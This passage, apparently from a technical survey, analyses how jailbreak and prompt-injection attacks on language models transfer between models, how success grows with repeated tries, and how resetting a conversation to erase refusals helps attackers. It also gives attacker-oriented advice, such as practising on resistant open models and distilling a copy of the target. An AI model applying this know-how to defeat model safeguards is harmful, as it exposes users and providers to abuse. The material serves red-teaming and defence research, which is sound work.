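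The size of the practice model also matters, at least for images. UltraBreak generally transferred better when Cui and colleagues tuned it on a 7-billion-parameter model than on a 2-billion one, and worse as the target grew from 3 billion to 32 billion. This may partly explain why it failed on GPT-5 when conversations from the much larger gpt-oss-120B succeeded. But those conversations were also readable, and AGR's results suggest that readable attacks can transfer well even from an 8-billion-parameter model. The conversations were also the best 40 from a long search, so 70% overstates how often a typical attack would transfer. The judge was gpt-oss-120B itself, and nobody checked its verdicts by hand.

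Newer targets are often harder to attack, but not always. UltraBreak raised compliance by 10 to 14 percentage points on three small or older closed models, including Claude 3 Haiku from 2024, and by almost nothing on GPT-5. But Wu and colleagues' attacks worked better on Gemini 3 Pro than on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and slightly better on GPT-5.1 than on GPT-4.1.

The developer seems to matter more than the model's age. In all three studies that included Claude models, attacks succeeded less often on them than on OpenAI's or Google's. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 26 of the 40 conversations outright, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25, and GPT-5 refused 4. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues credit Anthropic's safety training. But they queried the models through the companies' services, so filters outside the model could also be responsible, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. None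 of these studies tested the closed models released in autumn 2026.

### From stronger to weaker models

Attacks often transfer much better from one model to another than in the reverse direction. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues developed attacks on each of four open models and replayed them on the other three. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Practice model | On Qwen3-8B | On gpt-oss-20B | On Llama 3.1 70B | On gpt-oss-120B |
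|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |

Attacks found on gpt-oss-120B worked on Qwen3-8B 70% of the time, but attacks found on Qwen3-8B worked on gpt-oss-120B only 2% of the time. The difference seems to depend on how well each model resists attack rather than on its size. Llama 3.1 70B is more than three times the size of gpt-oss-20B but easier to jailbreak. Attacks found on gpt-oss-20B worked on Llama 70% of the time, while those found on Llama worked on gpt-oss-20B only 8% of the time.

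Part of the reason is probably that the search stops working on a request once it finds an attack with the top score. A crude attack is often enough on a weak model, so the search often stops before it finds one that would get past stronger defences.

Wu and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt that model size explains how well attacks transfer. Attacks found on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 56.5% of the time on the larger Qwen2.5-32B, but only 41.9% on the 7-billion-parameter version and 35.5% on the smallest. A very small model may fail to follow a complicated prompt well enough to give a harmful answer.

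An attacker preparing for a closed model should therefore practise on the most resistant open model available, which may not be the largest. The attack will often have to transfer from a weaker model to a stronger one, which is the harder direction.

### Models built from a published base

Many companies fine-tune an open model instead of training their own. They may keep the resulting weights secret, but anyone can download the original. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to weights that took far more training to produce, so attackers should do much better developing their attacks on the original than on an unrelated model.

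The vision-language models in Gupta and colleagues' experiment are such derivatives. Their developers had joined an image-processing component to an existing language model and trained the combination further. The text suffixes seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model, while sharing an image component made little or no difference. Gupta and colleagues call this only "some indication", and they attacked only the derivatives, not the original language models.

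Models built from the same base model can differ in how vulnerable they are to the same attacks. The Dolphin models are fine-tuned versions of other companies' open models. In Wu and colleagues' tests, attacks from Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 33.4% of the time on Mistral's own chat version of Mixtral 8x7B and 58.9% on the Dolphin version. For Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's chat version was the more vulnerable, at 41.2% compared with 31.7% for Dolphin's. Because the attacks came from an unrelated model, these results don't show whether a derivative inherits particular weaknesses from its base model. A direct test would develop attacks on one base model and try them on many of its derivatives, which none of these studies did.

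Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the training examples are harmless, so the fine-tuned model may be easier to attack than the original. A company that adapts an open model should at least test its version against the attacks already known to work on the original.

### Building an approximate copy from a service's answers

An attacker who has neither the target's weights nor a closely related model can try to make a practice model behave more like the target. The attacker sends the target many questions, records the answers, and fine-tunes an open model to give similar ones. Developers use this technique, called distillation, to make small models imitate larger ones, and an attacker can use it on any service that returns text.

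Angell and colleagues tested this with three pairs of open models from different families. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-14B on Gemma 2 27B's answers to 52,000 harmless questions. They never sent Gemma a harmful request or a jailbreak, so a provider looking for attacks would have had little to notice. They also trained Qwen on 5,120 of its own refusals, because a model that no longer refused anything would be useless for practising jailbreaks.

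On their measure of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, this pair rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the gain came early in training, and then the scores levelled off. In all three pairs, attacks that the researchers developed on the practice model after training also worked better on the target than attacks developed on it before training, so the practice models had learned something about the targets' weaknesses from answers that had nothing to do with safety.

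Such a copy still scores well below the 1 that an exact copy would score on the same measure. More training on the same answers would probably not have closed the gap, because the scores levelled off early. The practice model also still refuses in its own way, so the attacker doesn't learn exactly which requests the target refuses. Angell and colleagues tested only open targets with at most 27 billion parameters, and a closed service would add a system prompt and filters that the attacker can't see.

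Some services have also leaked exact numbers from inside their models. In its last step, a language model multiplies its internal values by a large matrix to give every word in its vocabulary a score. There are far more words than internal values, so the scores follow a pattern that reveals the number of internal values and, with enough queries, most of the matrix. In 2024 Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this pattern to recover the whole matrix from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the number of internal values in GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

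Even then, the researchers recovered only one layer of each model, and only up to an unknown scrambling like the matrix Q in Gupta and colleagues' example. The recovered layer doesn't let an attacker run the model or calculate gradients through it. An attacker can do both with a distilled model, but that model is only an imitation, so the attacker still has to try attacks on the real service to find out which ones work.

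## How success grows with the number of attempts

An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again, but extra attempts help less than they would if all goals were equally hard. The attacker achieves the easy goals early, so most later attempts go toward the hard ones.

### Equal and unequal goals

Suppose an attacker has a single goal, and each attempt succeeds with probability p whatever happened before. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is:

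1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 9% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 61% after 10 attempts and 99.99% after 100. Even an attack that works on average once in a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts and almost always succeeds within 10,000.

Researchers usually test an attack on a list of goals, such as 100 harmful requests, and report the attack success rate at N attempts (ASR@N), which is the share of goals that the attack reached at least once in N attempts. Putting the average success rate for single attempts into the formula above gives too high an ASR@N unless the goals are all equally hard. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time on one goal in ten and never on the other nine. Its average success rate is 9%, but a hundred attempts at each goal will reach only 10% of the goals, and further attempts will not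 raise that share.

Most real lists are less extreme. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, to describe the spread of difficulty. With parameters α and β, the frequency of goals with success probability p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and the average of p is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, many goals have a success probability close to zero, and a smaller α means more of them.

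To find the share of goals that survive N tries, we average (1 − p)^N over this distribution:

share unreached = (1 / B(α, β)) × ∫ p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β+N−1) dp, for p from 0 to 1

Here B is the beta function, the constant that makes the frequencies add up to one. The N failures have only raised the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral is the same function with β + N in place of β. Therefore:

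ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

For large N, the share of unreached goals is approximately [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

In one simulation, Feng and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 4, which gives an average success rate of about 9%. The table compares the resulting curve with the curve for a list where every goal has a 9% chance of success.

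| Tries at each goal | Unequal goals (α = 0.4, β = 4) | Equal goals (p = 9%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

When N is large, ten times as many tries cuts the share of goals not yet reached to about 40% of what it was, since 10^(−0.4) is about 0.4. The attacker reaches half the goals within 18 tries but needs about 6,600 to reach 95%. The average number of tries per goal is infinite because a few extremely hard goals dominate the average, as happens whenever α is 1 or less.

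The formula also gives the chance that the next try will succeed after k failures, which is α/(α + β + k). In the example, this falls from 9% on the first try to 2.8% after ten failures and 0.4% after a hundred. It falls because each failure is evidence that the goal was hard all along, not because the goal has become harder.

All this assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. But the search programs described earlier use each result to revise their attacks, so their chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next.

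### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

In 2024 John Hughes and colleagues showed that repeated attempts can get a model to answer harmful requests, using an attack called best-of-N jailbreaking. A program makes random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambling words or changing capital letters, and sends each new version until one gets a harmful answer. The attack doesn't need the model's weights or word probabilities. They found that the success rate rose with the number of tries along a regular curve, so they could use a small number of tries to predict the success rate for a larger number. But the curve's slope varied across combinations of attack and model, and they had no theory of what determined it.

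In Feng and colleagues' account, the slope is α, and it reflects how many of the goals are nearly impossible. Their method makes n tries at each goal, estimates α from the pattern of successes and extends the curve:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 100 tries reach 74% of goals and α is 0.4, the share of goals still unreached after 1,000 tries should be 26% × 0.4, or about 10%.

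Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two automated judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumed each request's true success rate equaled its observed rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. It underestimates the effect of more tries because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will always fail. For random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini, the actual success rate under one of the judges was 93%, compared with predictions of 89% from Feng and colleagues and 77% from the simpler method.

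Testing each attack only once can misidentify the greater threat, because the attack that works best on one try may not work best over a hundred. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes did worse on a single try than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. They had overtaken it by 15 tries, and at 1,000 tries they succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

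The fitted numbers apply only to the attack, model, judge and list of requests used to obtain them, so a developer can't measure α once and reuse it for the next model.

### The shape of the curve

The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption, and other distributions that fit equally well at 100 tries can give different predictions at 10,000. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that unreached goals disappear faster than Feng and colleagues' formula predicts. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of a goal's success rate roughly follows a bell curve, so fewer goals are almost impossible. The exponent therefore keeps rising slowly with more tries instead of settling at a fixed α.

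Biroli tested this on two small Qwen models with 400 harmful requests. Most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which requires access to the weights. A separate test with random letter changes gave a similar pattern. Biroli fitted the formula to at most 100 variations of each request and then tried 10,000. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 within the first thousand, with no sign of levelling off. At an exponent of 2, ten times as many tries would reach 99% of the goals not yet reached.

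Feng and colleagues' formula also produces a rising exponent before it levels off at α, so a rise at the start does not refute it. The longer extrapolation is better evidence. Beyond 100 tries, Biroli's formula was off by a factor of about 1.2 on the unreached share for both models, while the Beta formula was off by about 1.7 and 1.9. On the smaller model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 tries. The dispute therefore matters little for a few hundred tries, but more for the tens of thousands that someone could run on a private copy.

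Earlier in 2026, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan reported that the curve eventually becomes exponential, which would mean that attackers succeed on the last requests very quickly. Biroli attributes this to short lists of test requests. Once only the hardest request on a list remains, the curve is that request's (1 − p)^N, which is exponential. When Biroli reran the analysis on random subsets of the requests, the curve became exponential earlier for shorter lists.

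The choice of judge may matter more than the choice of formula. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of the smaller model's answers as harmful, while the HarmBench project's judge flagged 0.3%. When people checked the flagged answers blind, they found that only 14% of Granite's were harmful, compared with 79% of HarmBench's. False alarms add up over many tries because a single one counts as a success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 63% of goals after 1,000 tries. Under the stricter judging, Biroli's formula also extrapolated better than the Beta formula, but up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded.

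Both studies used small or older models and treated each attempt as independent. Biroli does not expect the theory to describe attacks that improve as they go.

### Figures for recent models

Some developers now report attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. The table gives results for prompt injection, where an attempt succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Claude Fable 5.1 and the rest from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

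| Model | Test | 1 try | 10 tries | Most tries reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | – | 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0% at 200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 2026 version | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% at 15 |
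| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% at 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Same | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% at 15 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Same | – | – | 9.2% at 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browser, no safeguards | 2.6% | 9.1% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browser, with safeguards | 0% | 0% | – |

Because some goals are harder than others, repeated attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded less often than a constant success rate would predict. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Rival models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, had rates as high as 92% on the same benchmark.

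The rates for Fable 5.1 are so low that its curve is still almost a straight line. They are based on only five successful attacks in about 7,100 runs, and one of those was against an older model running in place of Fable 5.1. Because differences in difficulty between goals can only make the curve rise more slowly, a rate of 0.1% per try implies at most about 10% at 100 tries of the same kind. Five successes are too few to estimate how far below 10% the true figure would be.

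The 2026 version of the benchmark, run by the security firm Gray Swan, has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attacks came from public contests, and Gray Swan chose ones that worked on many models. Anthropic reports results only for models that the contestants had not targeted, since attacks tailored to a model do better against it. The benchmark therefore measures how well existing attacks transfer to a new model. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the other companies' models may have had some.

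Anthropic also reports results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios, using earlier Claude models. Shade gets 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan has since built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The next table shows results for both versions against models that reasoned before answering and ran without the special safeguards.

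| Model | Earlier Shade: tries that succeeded | Earlier Shade: scenarios reached | Stronger Shade: tries that succeeded | Stronger Shade: scenarios reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |

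With the earlier version of Shade, 9.3% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but none succeeded in nine of the 40 scenarios. If the scenarios had been equally hard, 200 attempts at each would have produced a success in all of them. Against Opus 5, only 2.7% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in each of 27 scenarios.

Safeguards can make each attempt much less likely to succeed without stopping a persistent attacker. Anthropic's probes inspect what an agent reads and flag likely injections. Against the stronger Shade attacker, they cut the success rate per attempt on Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%, but the number of scenarios in which Shade succeeded at least once fell only from 38 to 36. On Opus 5, the rate per attempt fell from 91% to 18%, and Shade still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

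Most of the figures for Fable 5.1 in these coding tests measure the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in its place when a filter for cybersecurity content is triggered. All of the stronger Shade's successes came from Opus 4.8's answers, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. In practice, an attacker can keep trying until the weaker model answers.

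Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the exact deployment and they risk being detected with each attempt. An attacker who has a private copy and can guess the deployment can come close to the test conditions.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. A defender can't infer from this general comparison how well either model would resist a thousand attempts, because the gap between two models can widen, narrow or reverse as attempts accumulate.

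### Goals that no number of tries reaches

If the attack has no chance at all against some goals, unlimited retries have a ceiling. Suppose a share z of goals has p = 0. Then:

ASR@N = (1 − z) × (success rate on the other goals at N tries)

If z is 10% and the other goals follow the earlier example, an attacker with 10,000 tries achieves 86% of the goals on the list instead of 96%, and can't achieve more than 90% with any number of tries.

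Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals on several open models. They compared random letter changes with an attack that presents the request as code to complete. They also tested SAGE, a defence that tells the model to judge whether a request is harmful before answering it. The table gives the number of goals reached.

| Attack and defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
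|---|---|---|---|
| Letter changes, no defence | 89 | 92 | 62 |
| Code form, no defence | 95 | 96 | 97 |
| Letter changes, SAGE | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Code form, SAGE | 67 | 22 | 15 |

For many goals, all 100 attempts failed, especially with the defence in place. When Zhang and colleagues counted only answers with usable details, the numbers in the last row fell to 24, 8 and 1.

An attacker who fails 100 times may still succeed with more attempts. After N failures in a row, the chance of success per attempt could be as high as about 3/N at the usual 95% confidence level, so 100 failures are consistent with a chance of up to about 3%. If the chance were only 0.03%, all 100 attempts would almost always fail, but 10,000 attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time.

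The distribution of successes across goals is a better clue to what more attempts would achieve. On Gemma, Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE and Llama Guard 3, a separate filter, against the code attack. Only 0.23% of tries got past SAGE, compared with 4.4% for the filter, yet the attack reached 12 goals against SAGE and 10 against the filter. The 23 successes against SAGE averaged about two per goal reached, so another few hundred tries would probably have reached more goals. The 444 successes against the filter all fell on the same 10 goals, where nearly half the tries succeeded, and the attack never reached the other 90.

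The attack sent the same text on every try, and the filter gives the same result for the same text, so retrying a blocked request is useless. Retrying helps if the wording changes. On Llama 3.1 8B with the same filter, the code attack reached 13 goals with fixed wording and 57 when it paraphrased the request before each try.

Even different wordings don't always count as new attempts. Paraphrases got through one filter on 26 fewer goals than letter changes did, and through another on 33 more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a variation helps only if it changes something the particular filter responds to. Trying a thousand variations that the filter treats the same way is therefore little more likely to succeed than trying one.

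A zero probability of success therefore applies only to a particular combination of goal and attack method. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5, although the earlier version had failed 200 times on each of 33 of them. Anyone who had seen only the earlier test might have concluded that most of the scenarios were safe. Switching to the stronger version probably achieved much more than further attempts with the earlier one would have.

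Training alone is unlikely to make the probability exactly zero, because a model that chooses words by chance gives every possible text some probability unless the software discards unlikely words. The probability of a harmful answer may still be so small that nobody could make enough attempts to get one. Limits outside the model, such as withholding a tool from an agent or restricting where it may get the details of an action, are a more dependable way to reach zero because they work the same way however often the attacker tries. An attacker facing such limits has to find a flaw in the surrounding software or choose another goal that the agent can carry out.

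## Resetting and replaying the target

An attacker can delete a model's refusal from the conversation and replace the message that prompted it. The attacker also learns more from each failure this way. If a conversation fails after six messages, it may be hard to tell which one caused the failure. The attacker can go back to the fourth, change only that one, and see whether the outcome improves. On a private copy, the attacker can also repeat the same random draws, so that any difference in the reply comes from the changed words.

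### Two answers from one random choice

Cryptographers have studied resets for decades, and they know exactly how much damage one can do to some protocols. The Schnorr identification scheme lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that it knows a secret number x without revealing it. Wichs and Singhal (2017), in *Lecture 18*, describe the scheme using a public number g and the prover's public key h = g^x, where x is too hard to calculate from h. It has three steps:

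1. The prover picks a random number r and sends a = g^r.
2. The verifier sends a random number c, called the challenge.
3. The prover answers with s = r + cx.

The verifier then checks that g^s = a × h^c, which holds if the prover used the right x. The answer doesn't reveal x, because the verifier doesn't know r. Anyone can write a convincing record of a run without knowing x, by choosing c and s first and then calculating the a that fits. An eavesdropper therefore gets nothing from a real record that they couldn't have made themselves.

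Now suppose that a dishonest verifier can rewind the prover to the point just after it sent a. The prover still has the same r, and the verifier sends it a different challenge. The two answers are:

s₁ = r + c₁x

s₂ = r + c₂x

Subtracting one from the other removes r, so x = (s₁ − s₂) / (c₁ − c₂).

The scheme does this arithmetic modulo a large prime number, but 11 is enough for an example. Let x = 7 and r = 4. The challenge 2 gives 4 + 14 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The challenge 5 gives 4 + 35 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11. The attacker subtracts the second result from the first and gets 7 − 6 = (2 − 5)x, or 1 = 8x, since −3 is the same as 8 modulo 11. The solution is x = 7, because 8 × 7 = 56, which is 1 modulo 11.

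*Identification Protocols Secure against Reset Attacks* (Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues, 2001) points out that the same attack breaks every identification protocol that works by proving knowledge of a secret. Cryptographers define "knowing" a secret to mean that an algorithm able to rewind the prover could extract it, so an attacker who can rewind the real prover can run that algorithm to get the secret. An attacker might return a stolen smartcard to its initial state by disconnecting the battery, or crash a device so that it resumes from an earlier state.

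### Protocols that survive resets

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (1999) required the proof to reveal nothing else even if an attacker runs the prover many times, resetting it and forcing it to reuse the same random numbers. They showed how to build such proofs for any statement in NP, the class of statements whose proofs a computer can check quickly. The construction relies on standard assumptions, such as that calculating x from g^x is hard.

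Bellare and colleagues applied similar techniques to identification. In one design, the verifier must commit to its challenge before the prover chooses r, and the prover calculates r from that commitment and a secret key. An attacker who rewinds the prover and keeps the same commitment has to send the same challenge, and gets the same answer. If the attacker changes the commitment, r changes too, so subtracting the answers no longer cancels r.

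In a simpler design, the verifier chooses a random message and the prover signs it, using a deterministic signature method that keeps no record of earlier signatures. An attacker who resets this prover and sends the same message gets an identical signature, and a signature on one message doesn't help the attacker forge a signature on another.

### Virtual machines restored with old random numbers

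Resets have also caused security failures in ordinary software. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and a snapshot saves its entire state, including any random numbers that a program has generated but not yet used. If someone starts the machine twice from the same snapshot, the program may use the same numbers twice. In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) found that this could break the encryption of popular browsers and web servers.

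Some people browsed the web inside a virtual machine so that they could undo an infection by restoring a snapshot. Ristenpart and Yilek restored the same snapshot twice and visited a different website each time. In all three trials, Firefox sent both sites the same secret value for deriving encryption keys, so either site could have decrypted the user's traffic with the other. Moving the mouse far enough before connecting prevented this, because Firefox mixed mouse movements into its random numbers.

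They also attacked the Apache web server when it used DSA, a signature method that, like Schnorr's scheme, reveals the secret key if it uses the same random number for two different messages. They started the server five times from one snapshot and compared the runs in pairs. With VirtualBox, a program for running virtual machines, all ten pairs revealed the key. With VMware, a similar program, zero to six did, depending on the setup. Apache added the current time to its random numbers, but a restored machine often began answering requests before it had corrected its clock.

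Ristenpart and Yilek proposed mixing the message into the random number, so that different messages would get different numbers even after a restore. A resettable protocol similarly calculates r from the verifier's commitment. The operating system wasn't a reliable source of fresh numbers either. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reported cases in which Linux's generator produced the same sequence every time a machine resumed from a snapshot.

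Snapshots have since become more useful to cloud companies, which can start many machines from a single one. According to *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), restoring a small virtual machine can take as little as 4 milliseconds, while starting one from scratch and loading a customer's program often takes up to a minute. To prevent the copies from sharing secrets, the software that runs virtual machines can give each one an identifier that changes whenever someone clones or restores it. The UAPI Group's specification *UAPI.14 VMGenID* describes how programs can treat the change as a signal to discard old random numbers.

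Linux now does this for its central generator, but Chalios (2022), in *#snapsafe*, warned that all other generators and identifiers on a cloned machine were still identical. The AWS presentation *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024) also called the mechanism "slightly racy", meaning a program might use an old value before it detects the restore.

### Erasing a refusal

A single reset does far less damage to a language model than to Schnorr's scheme, because subtracting one of the model's answers from another doesn't reveal a secret. Attackers use resets to explore different continuations of a conversation. Many chat products let users edit an earlier message or regenerate a reply, which starts a new branch, and the model's input includes only the current branch.

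*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and moves toward a forbidden request in small steps. When a model refused, the researchers edited the question and sent it again. Their automated version deleted the refused question from the target's conversation but kept it in the attacker's notes, and could do this up to ten times per conversation.

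An experiment on Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, shows why an attacker would rather go back one step than start again. Russinovich and colleagues asked the model for a paragraph containing a swear word. After two lead-up questions, it had a 99.9% probability of complying, but without the first question the probability was 17.3%. An attacker who had to restart after each refusal would need to rebuild the earlier conversation every time.

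In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) later measured how much it helps an attacker to return to an earlier point in a conversation. In the attack they built, a judge model scores each reply for harmfulness. If the score isn't higher than the best so far, the attack deletes that exchange from the target's conversation and usually tries again. The attacker still receives a separate summary of what failed and why. The researchers removed parts of the attack and measured the share of goals that each version reached at least once in five runs, with up to 20 messages per run.

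| Version of the attack | Target sees failed exchanges | Attacker remembers them | Goals reached in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | No | Yes, in a summary | 51.1% |
| No summary, but the judge explains each failure | No | Yes | 48.3% |
| No summary or explanation | No | No | 36.1% |
| No deletion | Yes | Yes, in a summary | 35.6% |

Deleting failed attempts from the conversation helped only if the attacker remembered them. An attacker that deleted and forgot them did no better than one that left them in, probably because it kept trying similar messages. When the attacker deleted them but remembered them, the share of goals it reached rose by about 15 percentage points.

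These figures average two tests, one on GPT-4o and one on Llama 3 8B, both released in 2024. The Llama test had only 15 goals, so a single goal changes the average by 3.3 points. The difference between the top two rows is smaller than that, but the 15-point drop is harder to attribute to chance. Novikova and colleagues also found a flaw in their rule for going back. Once a reply had scored very high without reaching the goal, hardly any later reply could beat it, so the attack wasted its remaining attempts. A better rule might increase the gain.

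Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, found that returning to an earlier point in a conversation mainly makes an attack faster. When their attack runs out of messages, it picks a promising earlier point, works out what went wrong after it, and resumes from there. It also keeps a library of tactics from earlier runs. Across nine models with a protective system prompt, it achieved 71% of its goals on average, compared with 61% for GALA, an earlier attack that restarts the whole conversation after a failure. Most of this improvement came from the library.

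Rahman and colleagues measured only the benefit of a partial reset over a complete one, because restarting a conversation is also a reset, whereas Novikova and colleagues compared deleting failures with leaving them in the model's context until the end of the run. Together the results suggest that an attacker gains most from removing a refusal from the model's context and remembering what caused it, and that the choice of restarting point matters less.

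The gains were smaller on the newest model tested, GPT-5.5. Rahman and colleagues' attack reached 61% of goals on one list and 60% on another, compared with 55% and 58% for GALA. The two-point difference on the second list is within the 2.5-point error they estimate for their automated judge.

After enough branching on a private copy, the attacker has one conversation that leads to the goal without any refusals. But each message after the first follows a particular reply from the copy, and if the target replies differently, the next message may no longer make sense. Some services let the attacker send the whole conversation at once, including the copy's replies. Otherwise, success depends partly on how closely the target's replies match the copy's.

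### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A program that picks words by chance gets its random numbers from a generator, and a number called a seed determines the whole sequence. Someone running their own copy can set the seed, or set the temperature to zero to remove the randomness. On a shared service, neither setting guarantees the same answer twice.

The remaining differences come from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such a small difference changes the model's choice only when the two most likely words have almost the same probability. But each word affects the choice of later ones, so the rest of the answer may diverge after a single different word.

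In September 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab named varying server load as the primary reason that nearly all language model services give inconsistent answers, whatever type of chip they use (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up its additions differently for different batch sizes. The researchers showed that the usual explanation until then, that a chip's many processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, was not the main cause. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins.

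Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the researchers sent 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the relevant parts of the software to add numbers in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first version of this fix reduced throughput, the amount of text a server can produce in a given time, by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later lowered the loss to about 34%.

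One user's demand for repeatable answers can slow down everyone else. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server produced 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests, but only about 415 when an eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower software. LLM-42 instead generates text at full speed, checks the requests that need to be repeatable, and redoes any part that fails. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that the standard software always works on the same shapes, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than the approach from 2025.

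Reusing stored calculations can also change a model's answer to the same request. Servers often store their calculations for the start of a conversation and reuse them when the same text comes back. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this can change the answer even when the server handles requests one at a time rather than in batches. An attacker who keeps branching from the same point is likely to trigger this reuse. The paper also cites research in which switching the software used to run a model changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. An attacker with the right weights may therefore get different results than the target's operator does if the two use different software.

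An attacker working alone on a private machine can avoid most of this variation by fixing the software, the seed and the batch size. An attack developed this way may still fail on a busy server if it depends on a choice between two words with nearly equal probabilities. To screen out such attacks, the attacker can test each one at several batch sizes and keep only those that work at all of them. If providers made their services fully repeatable, attackers would have less need for this check, but providers could replay incidents exactly when investigating them.

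### Agents that remember

Some AI agents keep notes between conversations, so starting a new conversation doesn't erase the record of an attacker's earlier attempt. Whether the attacker can still reset such an agent depends on where it keeps the notes.

If the caller sends the notes with each request, the attacker can delete a refusal from them as easily as from the conversation. Notes on the disk of the agent's virtual machine are harder to reach, but restoring a snapshot returns them to their earlier state. According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, snapshots in one of its cloud services include both the disk and the memory of running programs. An outsider usually can't order a restore. However, if the operator starts every session from the same snapshot and keeps the notes only on that machine, the attacker can get a fresh agent by opening a new session. An attacker who can crash the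 machine may also be able to make it resume from an older state, as with Bellare and colleagues' smartcards. Anyone who runs the whole agent on their own hardware can save the notes with everything else and restore them after each failure.

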